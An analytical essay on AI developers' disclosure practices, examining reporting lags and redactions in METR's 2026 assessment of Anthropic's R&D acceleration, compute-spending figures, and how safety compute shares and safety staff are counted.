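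Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the time between an internal advance and its disclosure matters more once models help build their successors, because any oversight has to happen in that time. For example, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Anthropic had reported quarterly with a 45-day lag, the newest figures available on 13 November would have been for the quarter ending 30 June, before any of the three models was finished.

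### METR's study of Anthropic

Information about those unreleased models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It is the best available test of what outsiders miss when they see only what a developer has released.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR neither asked for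 nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators did not all agree, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

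Including models from all developers gave a lower figure of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons for caution: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase.

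METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Readers of Anthropic's prospectus could not have worked this out, because the accounts did not separate training from other uses. METR guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, mainly by assisting human researchers. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR gave these polls little weight because a person's output is a poor guide to the whole company's progress.

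When Anthropic released its Haiku 5.5 model, it reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

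Outsiders could still test some of this, because METR published the graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it with different selections of models and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data well. So the last few months of data helped distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one, but did not determine the size of the change.

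### A figure just below two

Anthropic had data on the acceleration before METR published anything. In its public risk report in August, it stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

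The difference matters because Anthropic's policy considers progress "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted study, thinks it already has. Readers of the public August report could not have known how close the company was.

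The coarse wording of Anthropic's August statement hid the important information. A lag could not have caused this problem, because Anthropic published the statement while the July models were still recent. A more exact figure published in November would have been more useful for judging the threshold than the vague one in August, but it would have come too late for anyone who needed to respond in August.

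### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR said Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR said it had seen no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but that its understanding had changed several times during the study. Readers therefore have a tentative forecast without most of the reasoning behind it.

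Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that exactly what is driving the acceleration is commercially sensitive, and that publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

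The commercial reason is plausible for this material. METR's evidence included how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and where its progress came from, which would help a competitor more than a count of its chips would. Anthropic let METR publish a review of another part of the August risk report, on the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes, without redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But that review was brief and relied only on the internal risk report, so Anthropic had less to protect. Anthropic takes a broad view of what is sensitive, and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as its examples.

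METR objected that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Opinions from other experts would have been especially useful here, but the redactions prevented those experts from forming any.

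Readers lack information that would help settle one disagreement about AI progress. After METR's study, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The cause may therefore be large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which Anthropic could have adopted later.

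METR thought that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration a year later. The acceleration could be a one-time increase in speed if nostalgebraist is right, but if METR is right, each better model could speed up work on the next. METR had seen relevant historical data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but readers have to compare the two explanations without that data.

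### Delay and redaction

METR published its conclusions seven days after its access ended, much sooner than a quarterly report with a 45-day lag would have appeared, but readers never received most of the evidence. Under a delay, they would have waited longer and eventually received everything.

A late publication still lets people check old claims. If Anthropic released METR's full report in November 2027, it would be too late to change anyone's response in 2026, but researchers could see whether the evidence supported the 80% guess and whether Anthropic had been justified in withholding it. They would know better how far to trust METR's later assessments and Anthropic's later redactions. If the evidence is never published, neither organisation builds a record that outsiders can examine.

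Both of McCandlish's reasons should weaken with time, as competitors discover the same methods or better ones replace them, so they support a delay more strongly than permanent secrecy. He gave no date for releasing the redacted evidence, but said Anthropic was still weighing the decision and would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks. The company could have set a date on which it would either release each passage or explain why it was still sensitive, though some passages might well have stayed secret for several years. Under newer terms for evaluators working inside the company, METR can publicly dispute a redaction, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but disputing a redaction does not by itself let readers see the evidence.

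A marked redaction is still better than an omission that nobody can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Without that note, a reader could have taken the absence of redactions to mean that the report included all the evidence.

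## Which figures remain useful after a delay

How long a figure stays useful depends on how fast the quantity changes and how far ahead the reader is planning. A utility can use last year's contracts to decide where to build a power line, but yesterday's figures may be too old for someone responding to an emergency.

Investors pricing shares need recent figures. Month-on-month growth in Anthropic's revenue fell from 88% in February 2026 to 4% in September, according to an analyst's calculation in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Investors therefore wanted the October figure, which the first public S-1 left blank. The forecasting company FutureSearch calculated that Anthropic closed its first day of trading at about 19 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. An investor with only second-quarter revenue would have calculated a multiple of 28 for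 the same price.

### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment covers capacity that the supplier has yet to deliver, so a figure published months late can still describe future capacity. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If developers report 45 days after each quarter ends, the newest figure is never more than about 136 days old, and readers get at least seven months' notice of capacity booked that far ahead. If the figure is a year old, they get at most six months' notice.

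The payments extend further into the future than the deliveries. Only about $70 billion of the $895.4 billion in payments that Anthropic reported in November was due within 12 months. If Anthropic had published that total a year late, 92% of the payments would still have been in the future.

The total of a company's purchase commitments goes out of date faster than the individual contracts in it, because the company keeps signing new ones. Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. The older total was more than 80% below the newer one, but a forecaster could still have used it as a rough minimum, since new contracts mostly add to old ones.

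Cancellation rights make that minimum less reliable. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion, but once the initial periods end, the 90-day exit clause will leave only about $9.3 billion of payments binding at any time. econjared (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, counted $795 billion of compute commitments in the S-1, of which $516 billion (65%) was broadly non-cancellable. A developer could publish its firm and cancellable totals separately without revealing each contract's exit date.

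Even a firm commitment is a better guide to spending than to compute use. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot serve its customers if chips and data centres arrive late, and pays for idle computers if they arrive before customers need them.

Data centres may be finished later than their contracts specify. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centre projects for Anthropic with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Investors lent about $15.2 billion for them before construction began. The debt for one of the five, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest, which Epoch thinks partly reflects the risk of delay. If a developer's capacity is due to triple every year but all of it arrives six months late, a forecaster who relies on the contract dates will overestimate capacity by 73%.

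Reports on deliveries would help to correct such forecasts. The lenders financing Anthropic's five-year lease of Google-designed chips pay out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid around $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic disclosed each payment a quarter late, outsiders could still see whether deliveries were on schedule.

### A series and a single figure

Suppose a developer's capacity C grows by a factor of g every year. With a lag of L years, the public sees

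C(t − L) = C(t) / g^L.

If capacity grows at a steady rate, a fixed reporting lag lowers every figure by the same proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged. For example, if capacity triples every year and the lag is six months, each new figure is only 58% of the current level, but the figures still triple every year. Readers who know the growth rate can correct for the lag.

Anthropic's compute spending is a useful test. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) puts it at 251% of the company's $376 million in sales in the first quarter of 2025. The Russian news site The Insider's *Anthropic раскрыла убыток в $42 млрд и планы потратить $518 млрд* gives $7.33 billion for all of 2025. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that it rose 382% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Together with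 the half-year totals in the prospectus, these figures give a seven-quarter series.

| Quarter | Compute spending ($ billion, approximate) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.9 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 1.4 | 47% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.1 | 48% |
| Q4 2025 | 3.0 | 44% |
| Q1 2026 | 3.4 | 15% |
| Q2 2026 | 5.6 | 65% |
| Q3 2026 | 9.9 | 76% |

Anthropic had not published the 2025 figures by early 2026. With those figures, a forecaster who assumed that spending would keep growing by 46% a quarter would have predicted $9.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, only 7% too low. Someone who had just the figure for the last quarter of 2025 and treated it as current would have been 70% too low.

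That forecast was accurate partly by luck. The same method would have overestimated the first quarter of 2026 by 27%, because it could not have predicted the slowdown. In addition, the series measures spending rather than compute, and spending grew faster than compute in the third quarter, when Anthropic turned to expensive short-term capacity.

A series is reliable only if its definitions stay the same. Epoch AI assumes that a whole data centre draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment. If OpenAI switched from reporting the equipment's power to reporting the whole data centre's, and the ratio was 1.3, a real threefold rise would look like a 3.9-fold one. Measured growth also depends on the unit. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power grew about fourfold each year because newer chips do more with the same electricity, according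 to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Rounding can make figures less useful than a delay does. If OpenAI rounded its capacity figures of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 and 0.6 for 2024 to the nearest tenth, capacity could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3. Exact figures published a year later would have been more useful for measuring growth.

### Compute holdings and allocation shares

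Figures for compute holdings go out of date quickly because the industry installs chips so fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. That is more than Epoch's estimate of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But developers seldom give up much capacity at once, although SpaceX did when it rented out its Memphis data centre, so an old figure usually remains a fair minimum for current holdings.

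An old figure for the share of compute allocated to a given use doesn't establish even a minimum for the current share. Anthropic's software distributes work across its whole shared pool of chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). The company has not disclosed how quickly it can move capacity from customers to training. If a developer can move capacity within days, this week's share could be almost anything, regardless of last quarter's.

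Even six-month averages can change a great deal. In the first half of 2025, serving customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending. Applying 44% to its compute bill a year later would give an estimate of $3.9 billion, but the actual cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion. Old shares are more useful for studying the past, such as whether a developer has usually put most of its compute into research.

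### How accurate the outside estimates were

Late figures also let people test earlier estimates, and the delay doesn't make them less useful for this. For example, Epoch AI released its estimates of Anthropic's compute on 3 September 2026, nearly eight weeks before the public S-1.

Epoch's main estimate, 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, cannot be checked directly against the S-1, which contained neither chip counts nor gigawatts. Measuring the error would require Anthropic to publish how many chips of each type were running for it on 31 December 2025, including those its cloud partners used to serve its models. Anthropic could instead publish the power those chips used, if it also gave the mix of chips and said whether the figure included cooling.

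Spending allows a closer comparison.

| Quantity | Outside figure | Figure from the filings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion (press report used by Epoch) | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| Spending in Q1 2026 | About $3 billion (press report relayed by Epoch) | About $3.4 billion | −11% |
| Spending in Q2 2026 | About $6 billion (press report relayed by Epoch during the quarter) | $5.6 billion | +7% |
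| Yearly rate of spending at the end of 2024 | $3.58 billion (Epoch's own estimate) | About $3.1 billion (extrapolated) | +15% |

The first three rows measure the accuracy of press reports, not of Epoch's methods. Part of the 7% error for 2025 may come from different definitions, since the reported figure covered cloud compute and the filed one covered "compute and infrastructure".

Only the last row tests an estimate that Epoch made itself. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's accounts give totals for a period, not a rate on a particular day. Anthropic spent about $0.94 billion in the first quarter of 2025, or $3.8 billion at a yearly rate. If spending grew during that quarter as fast as it did from that quarter to the next, the yearly rate on 31 December 2024 was about $3.1 billion. If spending was flat, the rate was $3.8 billion and Epoch's estimate was 5% too low. Both rates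 fall within Epoch's 90% range of $2.73–4.47 billion.

The filed spending also offers a rough check on the chip estimate. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents throughout the first quarter of 2026, it paid about $1.32 per hour for each, close to the $1.20–1.50 that Epoch assumed for Meta's cloud contracts. But the ends of Epoch's range for Anthropic imply prices of $0.91 and $1.86, neither of which can be ruled out, so the check does not narrow the range much.

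The quarterly figures also help explain why Anthropic's spending in 2025 looked low for its estimated power capacity. Anthropic spent about three times as much in the last quarter as in the first, which supports Epoch's suggestion that much of the capacity arrived late in the year. But OpenAI was also growing fast, and without its quarterly spending nobody can tell how much of the gap the timing explains.

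Rivals who read the press already knew Anthropic's total spending to within about a tenth, so withholding the total gave the company little protection. They had no comparably good estimate of its chips or how it used them.

### Quarterly compute spending by use

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that developers disclose their quarterly spending on compute, broken down into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference. Mid-training adapts a model to particular tasks or subjects, and post-training shapes its behaviour, for instance with human feedback. The proposal does not specify a delay before publication.

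Tomei and colleagues want markets to reward careful developers through auditing, investors' due diligence, insurance and procurement. They say investors could use the compute breakdown in due diligence to see how a developer balances innovation, safety and efficiency. They also argue that standard disclosures of this kind would support auditing, insurance and procurement.

Figures published a quarter, half a year or a year late would still be useful for auditing, because an auditor checks a period that has already ended. They would be only partly useful for due diligence. An investor who plans to hold shares for five years could learn a developer's priorities from a series published half a year late, and would still learn something from one published a year late. An investor deciding what to pay this week would need figures published at most a quarter late, given how much Anthropic's results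 changed between the second and third quarters of 2026.

An insurer that sells a one-year policy has to rely on the information it had at the start until the policy ends. With quarterly reports and a one-quarter lag, the newest figures could be almost six months old when the policy starts and 18 months old when it ends. With a one-year lag, those ages rise to 15 and 27 months. A one-quarter lag seems workable if the policy obliges the developer to report large changes in the meantime. A half-year lag is doubtful, and a one-year lag is too long.

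Delay would harm procurement most because a buyer wants to know about the model on sale. With a one-quarter lag, the buyer might still see what the developer spent while building that model. With a half-year lag, a newer model may have replaced it by the time the figures come out, and with a one-year lag this is likely. Only a large customer could avoid the problem by demanding current figures in its contract.

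Spending in dollars can also give a misleading picture of a developer's priorities. If a developer buys expensive short-term compute to serve its customers, inference's share of spending rises even if its share of chips does not. Publishing chip-hours alongside the dollars would solve this.

### The longest tolerable age for each decision

People planning electricity supply need to know how many megawatts new data centres will use, where and from what date, so a total of $895.4 billion is of almost no use to them. IBTimes UK notes that new data centres can require grid connections, network upgrades and more generation. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Local utilities learn about a project when its developer applies for a connection, so published figures would mainly help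 regulators and the public. They could use contracts up to a year old if the sites were still at least a year from opening.

Figures published late can still show whether a developer kept a promise, as long as they cover the period of the promise. For example, Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Anyone could check this against the final bills years later, but a late check cannot prevent charges that electricity customers have already paid.

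The table ranks figures from the least durable to the most. The limits come from the author's own reasoning, not from any of the works cited. With a six-month limit on a figure's age, quarterly reports can lag by only three months.

| Figure | Decision served | Longest tolerable age (author's reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Location and current use of the chips involved in an incident | Responding to an emergency | Hours |
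| Weekly allocation shares | Questioning a surge in capability research | Two weeks |
| Quarterly revenue and compute costs | Pricing a company's shares | Four and a half months |
| Quarterly compute spending by use | Setting insurance terms | Six months |
| Firm purchase commitments with delivery dates | Forecasting next year's capacity | Six months |
| Contracted power by site | Planning electricity supply | One year, if the site opens at least a year later |
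| Yearly compute holdings in a consistent series | Forecasting long-term growth | Eighteen months |
| Spending covered by a promise | Checking whether the developer kept it | Several years |
| Past compute and spending totals | Testing outside estimates | No limit |

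## Safety spending reported late

Publishing a figure late does little harm if the figure stays useful when it is old, but the delay should still benefit the developer. It is hard to see how delaying safety spending figures does. A rival that learns a developer puts 6% of its research compute into safety cannot use that number to train a better model, win a customer or negotiate a lower price for chips.

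No law required Anthropic to publish its safety share, so the company evidently thought publication would do it no serious harm. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic plans to publish the same measures regularly. OpenAI published its perplexity scores without delay, although they describe its core technology much more closely than a safety share would.

### What a rival could learn

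The best argument for protection is that a safety figure can reveal the size of the whole research budget. If a developer reports that it used 30 million H100-hours for safety work in a quarter, and that this was 6% of its R&D compute, anyone can calculate that the total was 500 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 229,000 H100s running continuously for the quarter. If the developer rounded the 6% to the nearest whole number, the true total is between 462 and 545 million. Rivals have no outside estimate as good as that, because Epoch AI's estimates combine research and inference compute.

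Rivals would want this total. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which researchers supply ideas and R&D compute tests them. The rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

By this formula, a developer that doubles its R&D compute while its research labour stays the same speeds up its software progress by about 37%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for that expansion reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. The total therefore matters to the public debate about what drives AI progress, as well as to competitors.

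A developer can publish the percentage it spends on safety without delay and keep its total spending private, as long as it doesn't disclose the dollar figures elsewhere. Anthropic published its 6% safety share in September, and 39 days later its prospectus showed that it had spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Six percent of that is about $360 million for safety in six months. This estimate is rough because the 6% comes from a single week in July, and some internal use may not be R&D. But if Anthropic had published its safety spending in dollars in September, competitors could have estimated its research budget more than a month before the prospectus came out.

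Another argument for delay is that some safety work also makes models more capable, so revealing it would help competitors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's study. But this concern applies to research methods and results, which a company-wide percentage doesn't reveal. A delay might be justified for a list of safety projects and the compute each one used.

Competitors might also infer from a jump in safety-testing compute that a release is near, because developers test a model heavily before releasing it. If testing rises from 1% to 3% of R&D compute for a few weeks while other safety work stays at 5%, the weekly safety share would go from 6% to 8%. Delaying disclosure by a month or two would remove most of this risk, and reporting a quarterly average would blur the jump. However, there is no recorded case of a competitor using a safety figure this way, and competitors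 have other signs of an approaching release, such as trials with selected customers.

A developer that spends a low share of its budget on safety may also fear that disclosing the figure would lead staff to leave or regulators to ask questions. These risks do not justify a delay, just as the risk of losing a customer does not justify delaying disclosure of a chip shortage.

### Anthropic's week in July

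Anthropic published its 6% figure on 17 September 2026, 59 days after the end of the week it covered (13–20 July). Alongside it, the company published measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what counted as safety work. Alignment research is work on making models act as their developers intend, interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a model, and evaluations test how a model behaves.

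Soni reported that Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Anthropic also warned that compute does not fully measure investment in safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company pointed out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Anthropic added that it would expect all its measurements to change if developers agreed to slow frontier development together.

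The warning about human expertise matters when people compare the 6% with a target. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, so safety's share of compute is not the same as its share of the budget. If a developer spent 80% of its R&D budget on compute and the rest on salaries, and safety received 6% of the compute and 20% of the payroll, safety's share of the budget would be 8.8%. That is still far below a third, but it is nearly one and a half times safety's share of compute.

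### What the 12% measures

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and news organisations disagreed about its meaning. Soni, Infobae, Mint and Business Today all gave it as safety's share of the compute used for R&D that AI led or carried out. So did Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an Israeli report published the day after the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), published five weeks later, reported instead that AI-driven work made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, in which case the figure does not measure safety work at all. Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

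The first reading is very probably right. Five accounts give it, and Ghaffary's range also fits it, since 6% would apply to all R&D and 12% to the part led by AI.

On the first reading, safety took 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D but only 6% of all R&D compute. AI-led work then cannot have used much more than half of the total, or its safety projects alone would have exceeded the overall 6%. Readers can check this limit against later figures. If AI-led work used 26% of R&D compute, matching the share of R&D work that Anthropic said Claude led in August, safety would have received about 4% of the remaining compute, a third of its share of AI-led compute. This is only an illustration, because the 26% measures work rather than compute. EconoTimes' reading implies that AI-led work used 12% of R&D compute, but not how much of that went to safety.

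The mistake can be large. For example, a developer might use 150 million chip-hours, with 100 million going to R&D and 6 million of those to safety. A reader who took the top of Ghaffary's range as a share of all compute would estimate 18 million chip-hours of safety work, three times the real amount. The term "monitoring" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's monitors screened more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August, which also takes compute, and a reader cannot tell from Ghaffary's description whether the 6% is for research, this screening or both.

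A developer can prevent most of this confusion by stating with every percentage what total it is a share of and which dates it covers, as in "safety work's share of the compute used for AI-led R&D, 13–20 July". Waiting longer to publish doesn't help; EconoTimes had five more weeks than the others and still gave the less likely reading.

### Counting safety staff

Work that depends on people can be measured by staff numbers instead of compute. In 2026, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (at most 3.4%). A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint reported the count after the four companies declined to give the columnist their own numbers.

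Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work. It defined safety work broadly, to include keeping AI tools in line with human values, making them secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. It also considered people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and people who had taken part in programmes that pay for reports of software flaws. The method could include some people who do little safety work and miss others whose profiles don't mention it.

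OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic was the most specific, saying that safety work was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. This is a fair criticism of any count based on job descriptions, because an engineer who spends half the week on safety may not be counted.

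Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be about 7%. It would have had to miss nine out of ten for the share to reach a third. However, the 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and administration, so safety's share of research staff alone would be higher.

Headcount is also a poor guide to influence. The same columnist notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page document setting out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The columnist took this as a sign of neglect, but it equally suggests that a little labour can affect every conversation a model has.

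Commercial secrecy is a weak defence for withholding these numbers. A competitor's recruiters can find anything on LinkedIn that Glass.ai can, and they want names, which a total does not give them. An official total would have given rivals almost no new information and would have settled the companies' dispute with Glass.ai. The companies could have published it immediately, with a note on how they counted people who divide their time.

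### Growth without a level

In its reply to the column, OpenAI said that it had large and growing teams working on safety. This may well be true, but readers can't judge whether the teams are adequate without knowing their size. A doubling, for example, could mean growth from 20 people to 40 or from 500 to 1,000.

A growth rate for safety spending can hide a decline in its priority. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. If its safety spending had doubled over the same period, Anthropic could have accurately reported 100% growth even though safety's share had fallen from, say, 6% of the compute bill to about 4%.

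Better record-keeping can also look like growth in safety work. If staff log 60% of their safety work in January and 90% in September, the documented amount rises by half even if nobody does any more work. To rule this out, a developer would have to publish the amount for both months and explain any change in how it kept its records.

OpenAI has set itself a higher standard in *Research acceleration* (2026), which argues that democratic control of AI requires informed public debate about the capabilities, risks and safeguards of highly capable systems, and that the public needs to know how those systems are driving research inside the laboratories. Publishing the level of safety spending, even several months late, would contribute more to that debate than publishing its current growth rate, because readers can calculate growth from the levels at two dates but cannot calculate the level from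 growth alone.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. According to the column in Mint, the company also promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Gan describes a narrower promise of 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by the time of the promise, to be used over four years for aligning superintelligence.

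The difference between the two versions grows with OpenAI's capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. If it had secured only the 0.2 gigawatts when it made the promise, a fifth of that would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its 2025 capacity. A fifth of its 2025 capacity would be 0.38 gigawatts, more than nine times as much. "Secured" may also have included capacity that OpenAI had contracted but not yet received. If it had secured a full gigawatt, the promise would come to about a tenth of its 2025 capacity. Without the starting amount, nobody outside the company can say how much compute it promised.

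The phrase "over four years" also leaves the schedule open. OpenAI could have set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips from the first day, or started with very little and caught up in the fourth year. Either schedule would fit the wording, but the first would have given the researchers much more compute early on.

Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Sutskever and Leike had left. This is not conclusive evidence that the company abandoned its promise, because the promise was about compute, which OpenAI could have given to other teams working on the same problem, and the four years do not end until 2027. OpenAI's current safety work doesn't show that it kept the promise either, since some of that work, such as work on the mental health of ChatGPT's users, is not research on aligning superintelligence.

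OpenAI could have shown whether it was keeping its promise by publishing three numbers: the compute it had secured when it made the promise, the amount it meant to provide each year, and the amount it actually used for this purpose. It could have published the first two in 2023 and the third once a year. Even with a one-year lag, the first annual figure would have come out in 2025, about two years before the promise ended. Staff, investors and journalists could then have asked for a correction while there was still time to make one.

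Disclosing most of this information would have carried little commercial risk. The 2023 total was the most sensitive of the three, because competitors could have compared it with their own, but OpenAI has since published its power capacity for that year. OpenAI could also have stated its progress as a percentage of the amount promised, such as "we have used 15% of it so far", which would have shown whether it was on schedule without revealing the size of the promise.

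### Where safety work ends

These figures all depend on what the developer counts as safety spending. Much research makes models both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions accurately makes it less likely to do something harmful and more useful to customers. Studying a model's inner workings may uncover hidden aims and suggest a better way to train the next model. A test for dangerous abilities also measures progress in those abilities.

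Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models for any of these purposes. They classify research with minimal effects on capabilities as non-capabilities R&D. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a developer cannot use non-capabilities compute to make large gains in capability.

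Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter than the one Anthropic used for its July week. Suppose that of every 100 chip-hours of R&D, 3 serve only safety, 3 serve mainly safety but also help capability noticeably, 4 serve both equally, and 90 serve only capability. Dean and Larsen's rule gives a safety share of 3%. Of the mixed work, Anthropic counted only the equal cases as capability, so its rule gives 6%. A developer that counted everything with a safety benefit would report 10%.

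Dean and Larsen's rule suits their purpose, which is to check that developers are slowing down. Counting capability research as safety would be dangerous there, so it makes sense to accept that some safety research will be counted as capabilities. The rule is too harsh for judging how much a developer cares about safety, because it gives no credit for safety methods that also make models more useful. Their non-capabilities category would also include some work that isn't safety research, such as a study of AI's effect on employment.

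A developer's reported safety share depends as much on the total it divides by as on its rule for what counts as safety. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure from a developer that is not slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D and 4% to non-capabilities R&D. Another 4% runs safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse by customers, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, the developer could report any of four safety shares, depending on whether it counts the classifiers as safety and whether it divides by all compute or only R&D compute.

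| Work counted as safety | Total | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All R&D compute | 6% |
| Safety research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and safeguard classifiers | All R&D compute plus the classifiers | 11% |

Dean and Larsen propose that the developer apply the rule to thousands of separate jobs using a mix of AI and human classification, and that an outside auditor check the result. The developer would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with greater weight on those using more compute. If 10% of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project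 from its description.

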